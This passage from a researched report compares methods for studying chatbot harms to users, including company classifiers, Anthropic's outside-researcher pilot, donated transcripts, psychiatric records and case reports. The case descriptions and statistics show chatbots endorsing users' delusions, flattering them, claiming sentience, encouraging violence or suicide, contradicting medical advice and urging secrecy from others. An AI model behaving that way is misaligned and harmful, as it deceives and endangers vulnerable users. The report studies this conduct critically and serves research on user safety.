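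Errors can also add up when a company counts users. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and the company counts every user with at least one flagged message. It would then wrongly count about 0.05% of people who send 50 messages a week, which is most of OpenAI's 0.07%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it requires more than one flagged message or checks its results in some other way.

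False alarms can also hide a real improvement. If a better chatbot halved the real cases in the example, from 500 to 250, flagged conversations would fall by only 16%, from about 1,450 to 1,225. A change to the classifier could easily shift the count by more than that.

### The outside-researcher pilot

Anthropic's pilot, announced in August 2026, let three outside groups design their own studies: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Each used Anthropic Insights, formerly called Clio, to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford and Oxford groups studied chats with Claude. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to estimate how much time it saves.

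The research groups wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them and gave the groups the cluster descriptions and counts. Since nobody could read the Claude conversations, Anthropic had the groups first try their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. The groups could then revise their questions one last time. But WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's ordinary traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude. Anthropic's own researchers, by contrast, can spend weeks refining a question on Claude data.

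The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic requested some corrections to how the groups described its method, but had no right to change their conclusions. Before releasing the results, Anthropic checked every cluster and removed or edited 1.8% of METR's, 1.9% of Stanford's and 3.33% of Oxford's. The removed or edited clusters contained 2.96% to 4.28% of each group's conversations. Anthropic says it withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but shared most of what it found about misuse. According to the Stanford paper, however, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage policies. If so, the results would reveal less about misuse than Anthropic suggests.

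### What the Stanford group found about delegation

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, examined how much is at stake in the work people bring to Claude. They classed a task as "consequential" if it affected other people, was hard to undo or could do serious damage within an organisation, and as "high-stakes" if it was irreversible or could have major public, financial or legal effects. These two classes made up 56% of the conversations with a task they could assess.

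About 37% of all Claude conversations involved such tasks. Anthropic's announcement says over half, but that excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. Similarly, the paper's finding that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations excludes the 30% in which the user was not trying to learn anything. Including them lowers the figure to 47%.

The result most relevant to regretted messages is that users took Claude's output without changes in 21% of conversations about the lowest-stakes tasks and 13% of those about the highest-stakes tasks. More often, they reworked it. Shao and colleagues suspect that the true share of unchanged use is even lower, because some people edit the text after leaving the chat. However, a user who asks Claude for three revisions of a breakup text and sends the last one word for word could count as having reworked or criticised the output.

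The researchers also designed their scale mainly for work. Their examples of high stakes include contracts and regulatory filings, and personal health and lifestyle came near the bottom of their ranking. A message to an ex-partner can't be unsent, but only one person receives it, so it might not rate as serious under their method.

In 72% of conversations, the user led and Claude assisted, which Anthropic describes as people directing and overseeing the work. Leading a conversation does not protect a user from false beliefs. Many delusional spirals would probably count as led by the user, because the user often supplies the theory and decides where to take it next.

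The accuracy of all these labels is uncertain. For each question, the team labelled ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared the results with Claude Haiku 4.5's. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and the team reworded the questions until it got all ten right. Because the team tested the questions on the same conversations it used to improve them, the final score doesn't show how well the questions work on other conversations. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 74%.

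Shao and colleagues then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the answers were spread across the categories. On their scale, 0 means every conversation got the same label and 1 means all labels were equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. That score shows that the model used several labels, but it doesn't measure whether the labels were correct, since random labels would score close to 1.

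### What the Oxford group found about emotion

The Oxford group studied how people feel while using Claude and how this relates to Claude's behaviour. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm, and they pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed. They became more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. States such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday internet browsing.

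These are correlations within conversations, so they don't show whether Claude's warmth cheers people up or cheerful people get warmer replies. A language model also judged both the users' emotions and Claude's behaviour from the same text. If it labels Claude as warm and the user as happy just because an exchange is friendly, warmth and happiness will seem more closely linked than they are. METR could compare Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with times recorded in an earlier study of developers, but no similar record exists of how the users in the Oxford study felt.

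Positive emotion is also a poor sign of safety. In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that users typically became more positive as they talked, which it took to suggest that Claude was not reinforcing negative patterns. But a user might also sound happier because Claude has just confirmed their grand theory. Likewise, the eccentricity the Oxford group found could reflect either a lively discussion of philosophy or the early stages of a delusional spiral.

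### Questions that invent problems

The wording of a question can make harm appear in the results where none occurred. If a facet requires an answer for every conversation, the language model will give one even when the conversation offers no basis for it. Anthropic gives the example of a facet about the user's attitude to running. The model might label someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, because they seem to prefer sitting down.

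In a study of harm, this could produce falsely alarming results. Suppose a researcher asks, "What false belief did the chatbot encourage?" about 250,000 conversations, and 120 of them contain a serious case. The model will also name a false belief in the other 249,880. If just 1% of those answers sounded serious, there would be about 2,500 spurious cases, far more than the 120 real ones.

It helps to allow the answer "nothing notable" and to ask a yes-or-no question first to filter out irrelevant conversations. Shao and colleagues used both methods for some of their facets. But the filter can also make mistakes, and if it lets through 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will add 250 false cases to the 120 real ones.

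Rating scales have a related problem. In their WildChat tests, Shao and colleagues found that the model tended to choose 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, so they added a sixth point to remove the middle option. This forces the model to lean one way or the other, but gives it no more information to base its rating on.

Cluster descriptions can also make conversations sound worse than they were. In its instructions for naming clusters, Anthropic tells the model that names clearly describing harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". Claude also tends to look for something to criticise. Anthropic warns that Claude may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer given without hedging as "overconfidence". A description may also reflect the worst conversations in a cluster more than the typical ones.

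Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to estimate how common a behaviour is and clusters only to learn what it looks like. A second run on the same data would produce different clusters, and clusters that are too small to publish may be merged with unrelated ones. About 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one cluster. Anthropic's 2024 accuracy tests covered only topics, so they don't show whether clusters about users' emotions or Claude's behaviour are accurate.

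This advice also applies to the Claude study. Its main rates are less affected because they came from fixed categories that included "none". But its ranking of the ways Claude distorted beliefs came from cluster descriptions. If those descriptions used "sycophancy" for ordinary agreement, the study may have overstated sycophancy's role by ranking it first.

### Who decides what outsiders see

Critics argue that companies control too much of this evidence. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames technology companies' deliberate secrecy for much of what clinicians and policymakers still don't know. Steven Adler, who led safety research at OpenAI until late 2024, warns that companies prefer to publish material that makes them look good. Raicu quotes him in *About Chatbot Psychosis* and notes that OpenAI claimed, in the subtitle of its post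 about its estimates, to have reduced inadequate replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also has a legal interest in how people see the problem. By February 2026, a California court had combined several lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding, and more were coming.

The companies have nevertheless published unflattering figures. OpenAI's estimates led to headlines about hundreds of thousands of people in crisis, and Anthropic reported that potentially disempowering conversations had become more common. In the pilot, the outside groups chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic also released the data they received, so other researchers can check the groups' analysis.

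Researchers still get access only if the companies choose to give it. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, and the Anthropic team that supported the studies also had the final say over what to release. In a separate project in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support. Transluce used it to make more than 50,000 simulated conversations more realistic. Neither project set out to measure how often chatbots reinforce delusions or write messages that people regret.

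The clearest example of the problem is a facet that Anthropic removed from the Oxford results, in addition to the 3.33% of clusters. Anthropic strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions. This is plausible because it happens easily, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the descriptions. Unless there was also a privacy risk, Anthropic could have released them with a warning.

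OpenAI withholds the size of its sample, the rules for counting a user, and the sensitivity and specificity of its classifier. Privacy is a good reason for companies not to publish conversations, but publishing these details would expose nobody, and it would let outsiders estimate how many of the 0.07% are likely to be false alarms.

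## Transcripts donated by people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues could study delusional spirals without a company's help because their 19 participants donated their own chat histories, which contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Unlike in the Claude study, the team could open any conversation and read what came before and after a worrying message. But they can't estimate how common delusional spirals are from 19 people who came forward.

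### The donors and their stories

The team recruited participants through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them. Journalists referred others. The team left out logs that weren't in English, files it couldn't process and logs without any sign of delusions.

Two donors supplied 48% of the messages, one with 121,415 and the other with 67,759, while five donors supplied a single conversation each. Where the model is recorded, it is mostly GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

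Nine of the 19 developed pseudoscientific theories, nine had long discussions about whether the chatbot was sentient, and three felt that somebody was watching them. The chatbot explained physics wrongly to one user, who came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered them. Another user, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a character and fell in love with it. A third showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims about sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

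These stories show how an ordinary activity, such as writing a screenplay, turned into a spiral, which cluster descriptions leave out. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) also interviewed some participants for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, and the participants' accounts of the events matched their logs.

### From 53 draft codes to 28

There were too many messages to compare by reading them, so the team wrote a set of codes. Each code is a yes-or-no question about a single message, such as whether the user expresses suicidal thoughts. Five researchers read the first three logs in full and drew up 53 draft codes, based on what they noticed and on symptoms from psychiatric rating scales. In three rounds, people and a language model labelled the same messages, and the team discussed the disagreements and rewrote the codes. The team kept the 28 codes that were most worrying or most common.

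| Category | Number of codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5 | The chatbot praises the user, gives their ideas grand significance or explains away contrary evidence |
| Delusional content | 8 | The user endorses a delusion; the chatbot claims to be sentient |
| Relationship | 5 | Either side expresses romantic interest; the chatbot claims a unique connection |
| Mental health | 2 | The user reports a diagnosis or says they feel isolated |
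| Risk of harm | 8 | The user talks of suicide or violence; the chatbot discourages or encourages it |

Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each code, using the three preceding messages as context. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm and a few others required 9 or more.

Three earlier messages often give the model too little context. If a user and a chatbot agreed 200 messages ago to write a story about a conscious machine, the model receives only the last few lines of the story and may misclassify them as sincere belief. Its instructions were to ignore fiction, jokes, and widely held beliefs such as astrology and the common religions, but it can follow them only if the message or its immediate context makes clear that it belongs to one of these categories.

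The model's instructions also excluded anything the chatbot had drafted for the user to send to somebody else, so the study doesn't cover regretted messages, although the same method would work well for them. If Nadia, the nurse who regretted her breakup text, donated her history, researchers could read the draft and what she wrote the next morning.

### How often the labels were right

The team checked the model's labels on 560 messages, 20 for each code. They took half from messages the model had flagged and chose the other half at random. Three people labelled each message without seeing the model's answer, and the model agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time.

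That percentage is hard to interpret alone, because two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model answered "yes" for 53% of the messages, and a majority of the three human raters did for 34%. Random answers at those rates would agree 49% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or 0.566. The three people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.613 on a version of kappa for several raters. Some of the difficulty therefore lies in the questions, since people who have read the same definition still disagree about whether a message sincerely endorses a delusion.

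The model's errors were mostly false positives. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that people marked "yes", but it flagged 116 that they marked "no". Among the random messages, which better represent the full logs, the model flagged 49 and people flagged 25. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to find messages for people to check.

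Reliability also varies a lot between codes. People agreed with the model on 13 of the 14 messages it flagged as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and on 8 of the 12 it flagged as a user's delusion. For chatbot messages that overstate what the chatbot can do, the paper gives a kappa of 0.08 in its text and 0.25 in a table. The same table gives 0.03 for messages in which the chatbot expresses friendship. Each code was tested on 20 messages, so two or three different answers would change these scores considerably. The majority judged no message in the sample to explain away contrary evidence, so the test can't show whether the model would recognise such a message.

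### What the messages contained

On average, 15.5% of a participant's messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 29.4% of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. The sentience figure is the most reliable of the three because people nearly always agreed with the label.

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition, which is broad. It includes summarising what the user has just said, as a good listener also does, and the chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages. The more worrying pattern was a chatbot summarising the user's idea and then telling them that it was unique and would change the world.

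Fifteen of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The baseline is the average across all participants' conversations, including those of people who never flirted, so part of the increase reflects how romantic conversations differ from others, not the effect of a particular message.

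Messages with romantic interest were followed by more than twice as much conversation as other messages, and claims of sentience by the chatbot were followed by over 50% more. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations, so comparing what remains amounts to comparing total lengths. For example, a message halfway through a conversation with 100 messages left must belong to a conversation of about 200. The result shows that romance and claims of sentience are more common in long conversations. It doesn't show whether they keep people talking, and Moore and colleagues accept that these topics could be either a cause or a result of heavy use. The calculation also doesn't separate one person from another, so a few people who had both long and romantic conversations could produce much of the pattern.

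The chatbot's replies to people in crisis have drawn the most concern. Two researchers read every user message that the model flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. The table shows how often the chatbot responded in each way within the next three messages.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal statements | After violent statements |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
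| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or helped with it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One sentence in the paper says the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of cases, but the paper's chart and the team's later summary both give 33.3%. The 17% may have been confused with the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence, which was 16.7%.

Both figures are uncertain. The researchers checked the users' statements by hand but relied on the model to classify the chatbots' replies. In the validation test, people agreed with the model on only 3 of the 10 messages it had flagged as encouraging violence and 3 of the 10 it had flagged as discouraging it. Only two participants made five or more violent statements, so the percentages largely describe how chatbots answered two people, but they are still alarming. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed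 had killed his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to.

### Why the codes cannot diagnose anyone

The study has no comparison group. Chatbots praised or encouraged the participants in 65% of the chatbots' messages, but nobody knows how often they do the same for heavy users who remain well. If the rate is similar, praise alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. The researchers could measure that rate by applying their codes to ordinary chat histories, such as those Karnam's team bought from 300 ChatGPT users.

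The participants also selected themselves. SPIRALS, the Stanford-led group behind the study, opens its website by asking visitors whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot. That leaves out people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, as well as those still in a delusional spiral. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit, similarly notes that people eager to share their transcripts in public collections may be unlike everyone else. The SPIRALS team narrowed the sample further by removing logs without signs of delusions. The 15.5% therefore can't be used as an estimate for any other group.

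Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to these participants and do not classify conversations as delusional or not. Many of the codes also fit harmless behaviour. A novelist who discusses machine consciousness with a chatbot, thanks it warmly and gets a lot of praise from it could match several of them. The team had no diagnoses, so it couldn't test whether people with more matches were more ill.

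### Does the user or the chatbot drive the spiral?

A chatbot might only echo a delusion that the user brings to it, much as people once worked radio and television into delusions they would have had anyway. Or the user and the chatbot might strengthen each other's claims. An experiment that could distinguish these possibilities would be unethical, so Mehta, Moore and colleagues studied the order of messages in the same 19 people's logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026).

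They used the labels for whether each message endorsed a delusion, and asked how well earlier messages predict later ones. Influence can run along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each to their own later messages. For the user's next message, the model is roughly

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + influence from the chatbot + influence from the user's own messages

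The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Each delusional message adds to the influence along its path, and that influence then fades by a constant proportion each turn. The influence builds up if new delusional messages arrive faster than the old influence fades.

| Path | Strength of one message | Turns until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
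|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

To test whether the chatbot influences the user, Mehta and colleagues removed that path and fitted the model again. The full model predicted the messages better, but improved the measure of fit by only about 1%. The difference was still far too large to be chance, because with 390,000 messages even a small improvement is statistically significant.

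The researchers conclude that users have a strong but brief effect on chatbots, while chatbots have a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. Both effects lose more than half their strength within one turn, and the chatbot's becomes the larger of the two after about three turns. By then, a single delusional message from the chatbot raises the odds of one from the user by about 10%, compared with about 6% in the other direction. These effects matter because they build up over many messages.

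The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest accumulated influence on it, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. This is probably because a language model takes the conversation, including its own replies, as input when it writes the next one. Once it has told a user that they have discovered a new branch of mathematics, agreeing again is consistent with the text so far. If this is right, reducing flattery won't be enough, and a chatbot must also be able to retract claims it made much earlier in the conversation.

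Other explanations are possible. ChatGPT can carry saved instructions and memories into a conversation, and Moore and colleagues removed hidden system messages from the logs. A saved instruction to play a conscious being would make the chatbot's messages consistently delusional, and Mehta and colleagues' model would attribute that to the chatbot's earlier replies. The labels could also have created some of the links. The labelling model was given the three preceding messages, so it may have counted a user's "yes, exactly" as delusional partly because of what the chatbot had just said. Mehta and colleagues treat the labels as error-free, and acknowledge that patterns over time can't prove causation.

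Their results support the idea that user and chatbot reinforce each other, but do not show which one started it. The individual stories suggest that this varies. In the physics case, the chatbot made the original mistake, while in another case the user gave the chatbot long texts about machine consciousness.

### What the donors gave up

Stanford's ethics board approved the study, and the participants consented. Software called Presidio searched the logs for names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and the team replaced them with invented ones. The researchers then read the transcripts and sent the messages to Google's Gemini for labelling, so a second company processed them.

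The same group prepared short excerpts to test newer chatbots in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). Eight people checked the excerpts by hand and found identifiers that the software had missed. They could clean excerpts of up to 20 messages but considered it infeasible to clean longer ones reliably. The full logs went through the same software, so they probably still contain some identifying details.

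The full logs will stay private, so for the study of who drives the spiral, the team plans to publish only the yes-or-no labels, without text or times. These are enough to repeat the calculation. In August 2026 the team made 725 of the checked excerpts available to researchers who accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026). Those researchers must not try to identify anyone, link the excerpts to other data, pass them on, or use them for advertising, surveillance or insurance. These rules deter honest researchers from being careless, but someone reading the excerpts could still recognise a friend.

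The paper may expose more than the excerpts do. It summarises each participant's story in a few sentences, often with quotations from their chats, and some participants had already told their stories to newspapers. A reader who remembers an article about somebody with a similar discovery could recognise the participant and learn things the article left out, such as romantic messages to the chatbot. Those who spoke to newspapers had accepted some publicity, but probably not for every message.

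Donors also probably cannot give fully informed consent to share so much text. Rereading 121,415 messages at ten seconds each would take about 337 hours. Most donors must have agreed without remembering everything in their transcripts, including what they had written about other people.

The other people who appear in the transcripts had no say in the donation. The ethics statements in the group's papers discuss protecting participants but do not mention the people they wrote about. Stanford University's agreement forbids linking data in ways that could identify "any individual", which should cover them, but its separate ban on contacting people names only participants and institutions. A clause on third-party rights concerns only who owns the transcripts.

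The paper quotes from the log of the participant who died. That log includes their last conversation, so somebody else must have provided at least that part. Mehta and colleagues write that all participants gave informed consent, which can't be literally true of those final messages. American research rules offer little guidance because they define a human subject as a living person. Relatives may have good reasons to share such a record, above all to prevent another death, but they cannot know whether the person would have wanted strangers to read it.

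### Consent compared with aggregate analysis

Donors agree to a particular study and know who is running it. In an aggregate analysis such as the Claude study, the company samples conversations without asking the users, who accepted its general terms, perhaps years earlier. Most will never learn that their conversation was one of 1.5 million. But the analysis reveals very little about each user, whereas the 19 donors let researchers read deeply painful conversations.

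*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) asked people to judge invented situations in which someone shared chatbot data. Informed consent and anonymisation affected how acceptable they found the sharing. Whether the data went to a hospital or a technology company, and whether it was used for research or advertising, made no significant difference. If these answers reflect how people would feel about their own chats, a company can't assume that users will accept an analysis because its purpose is good, and would have to make sure the chats are really anonymous or ask for consent.

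Asking more people to donate transcripts would also improve the science. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, proposed that AI companies add an option to share one's chat history with researchers. It also asked lawmakers to protect researchers who build their own donation tools with users' permission but not the company's. An option shown to every user would attract some people who were never harmed, providing the comparison group that the study of 19 lacked. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases in which nothing bad happened, because those could show how strange conversations differ from dangerous ones.

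If more people donated transcripts, researchers would still miss most people who are in the middle of a delusional spiral, and more third parties would be exposed. For a study of regretted messages, researchers could limit that exposure by requesting only the conversation containing the draft and what the user wrote afterwards. They would have to request more to study delusional spirals, because nobody can tell in advance which of several hundred conversations mattered.

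## Psychiatric records, interviews and surveys

Psychiatric records, unlike the donated transcripts, include diagnoses and cover patients who see nothing wrong with their beliefs. Searches of these records found 38 patients in Denmark and 28 in Tennessee whose chatbot use may have made them worse. Both searches probably missed many cases, and neither can prove that a chatbot made anyone ill. Interviews and surveys add users' own accounts of how their beliefs began and ended, but contain almost nothing about regretted messages.

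### Searching patients' notes

Aarhus University's *New research* summarises the Danish study, in which researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in one region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched 10.7 million notes for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and for ten misspellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested. Only 181 notes, from the records of 126 patients, contained any of these terms. Two researchers read those notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients.

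Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The other 16 had mania, obsessions, depression, anxiety or other problems, with fewer than five patients in each category. The researchers counted several kinds of use as potentially harmful, including conversations that reinforced a delusion, compulsive checking, calorie counting and questions about suicide methods. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their illness or to feel less lonely.

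The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, but this is not the prevalence of chatbot harm among psychiatric patients. Only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot, and many more must have used one, since half of the patients were 27 or younger. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Claude" or "the AI". The 38 also make up 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but this is not the risk of harm for patients who use one, because staff are more likely to write down use that worries them.

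The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over the period. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, told Aarhus University that part of the rise probably came from greater awareness among staff. He believes the cases are "the tip of the iceberg", but accepts that the study doesn't show cause and effect. A patient whose delusions got worse while they were using ChatGPT might have got worse without it.

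*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Of 215,712 patients, 73 met their criteria. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 of them. Another 17 had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Counting every psychotic patient whose notes mentioned AI would have more than doubled the number of cases attributed to chatbot use.

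Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 ordinary users and 8 of the 28 patients with delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask more about recent events during a first episode than when a patient has had schizophrenia for many years.

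People may also have had psychiatric problems before their first psychotic episode. Twenty-four of the 28 had already received outpatient treatment, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that the chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases, and that it had worsened existing symptoms in 18. They put nobody in the category closest to a delusional spiral, which covers harmful stories that the user and chatbot develop together. This may be because doctors can note that a patient talks to ChatGPT all night without recording the messages.

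Of the 28 cases, 24 date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. That time makes up about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put 16 cases in it. But ChatGPT also gained many users over those years, and the study can't separate the effect of that growth from the effect of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Bergson and colleagues write that their rate of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's weekly estimates for psychosis or mania. The comparison means little, because their rate is the share of psychiatric patients who had a problem recorded during a period of more than three years.

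Neither team asked the patients for permission. The Danish region's legal office and Vanderbilt's ethics board waived the consent requirement. Asking would have biased the results, since a patient who thinks the hospital is part of a plot is unlikely to agree. Researchers read confidential notes about patients who didn't know about the study, and protected the patients' privacy by limiting what they published.

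The Danish team could not publish counts below five or describe individual cases, so outsiders can't find out what the 11 patients with delusions believed. The Vanderbilt team published counts of one. Its table shows, for example, that one of the 28 patients was Hispanic. But the table lists each characteristic separately, so someone who knew that patient could not use it to look up their diagnosis.

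### What a doctor can find out

Case reports give the detail that these searches leave out. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes "Ms. A", a 26-year-old woman who was admitted to a psychiatric hospital after she became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot had warned her that it could not replace him or recover his full consciousness, but it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. Later it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

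Her doctors knew that she had depression, anxiety and ADHD, was taking a prescription stimulant, and had started her conversations with the chatbot after 36 hours without sleep. Someone who had only the transcript might blame the chatbot alone. The doctors also established that she had never been psychotic before. Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

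Three months later the delusions returned. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had slept badly because of air travel, and she was using ChatGPT heavily again. OpenAI had replaced the model with GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that this second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests that she might have become ill the first time without it. But after reading her chat logs, they concluded that the chatbot had helped her first delusions to form and was not merely their subject. Because so much changed at once, her case can't show how much each change mattered. An outside psychiatrist told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause. UCSF (2026), which treated her, reports that Pierre prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", which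 leaves the cause open.

The evidence that a chatbot helped cause the illness is stronger in the case of a Danish student in his twenties, which his psychiatrists described in August 2026. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs and, according to his smartwatch, generally slept about eight hours a night. But he was under strain from his thesis, a foot injury and serious illness in his family. He uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept encouraging him and urged him to hide his thoughts from people who didn't understand.

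His case also shows how much doctors can miss without the transcript. He mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but nobody asked him more about it, and he kept using it during his stay. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full chat log, which made the grandiose nature of his delusions much clearer, and settled on a diagnosis of mania with psychotic symptoms. The student also revealed that he had still been psychotic when he left the hospital, had known what to say to get discharged, and had never taken his prescribed medication. Seven months after discharge, he was well and working full time.

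The Observer reported another case, in which a British man's doctors took months to link his psychotic episode to his long conversations with a chatbot. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. A search for "ChatGPT" could find such a patient's notes but no sign of harm in them.

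Chatbots can become involved at different points in an illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a London case in which a man in his thirties had been using several drugs before he became manic, and the chatbot then supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old who was already psychotic and improved little after six weeks of medication, while he spent more and more of his evenings alone with a chatbot. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had told her that someone she liked felt the same way, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also arrived at the hospital with total insomnia, a cold and a slight fever that a chat transcript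 would not have recorded, so doctors had to investigate physical causes.

Doctors are more likely to write up striking cases, so case reports can't show how often chatbots make patients worse or what a typical case looks like. They can show what is possible and suggest what doctors should ask about.

Case reports also expose far more about each patient than the record searches do. Calling the woman "Ms. A" hides her name, but her age, her medical profession and her late brother's job as a software engineer might be enough for a colleague to recognise her. Pierre and colleagues don't mention whether she agreed to publication or whether they changed any details. The Danish student gave written consent, commented on a draft and approved the final version. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard called for case reports written with patients'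 consent. Consent is the right standard, although it favours patients who have recovered enough to agree that they were ill.

### How users describe the beginning and the end

Yang and colleagues asked nine users how their spirals had developed. The interviewees included many of the people who donated transcripts to Moore's team. Most described first using the chatbot for something practical, such as work or a creative project. The conversations then moved towards emotional support, role-play or joint work on a grand theory, and the chatbot's praise led some users to treat it as an intellectual authority. Several came to believe that it was alive, and some became romantically attached without having sought a relationship.

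*Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), a poster on the same study, quotes interviewees on what they got out of the interactions. They described a need for discovery, visibility and recognition, and mentioned a "midlife crisis". One said the chatbot had been "planting seeds of grandiosity". They had also dismissed the concerns of relatives and others around them. A transcript might contain the user's side of such a disagreement, but it would rarely explain why recognition mattered so much to that person at that time.

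The poster gives only short quotations about how the spirals ended, which the team calls "the break". They include "I was just wrong" and remarks about taking up activities unrelated to technology and trying to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral. Not everyone gave up chatbots, and one explanation was "I'm too productive with them". The quotations don't show whether evidence, sleep, treatment or another person changed the users' minds, which is what somebody trying to help a relative would most want to know.

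Interviewees decide what to reveal in the 60 to 90 minutes, so an interview exposes much less than a full chat history. But interviewees also know how the episode ended, and may describe as manipulation what felt at the time like a joint discovery. The match between their accounts and the chat logs makes invented events unlikely but can't confirm what they remember feeling. The researchers also recruited from an online community for people who had been through such spirals, so their study, like the transcript study, largely misses people who still believe.

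### A survey of users and relatives

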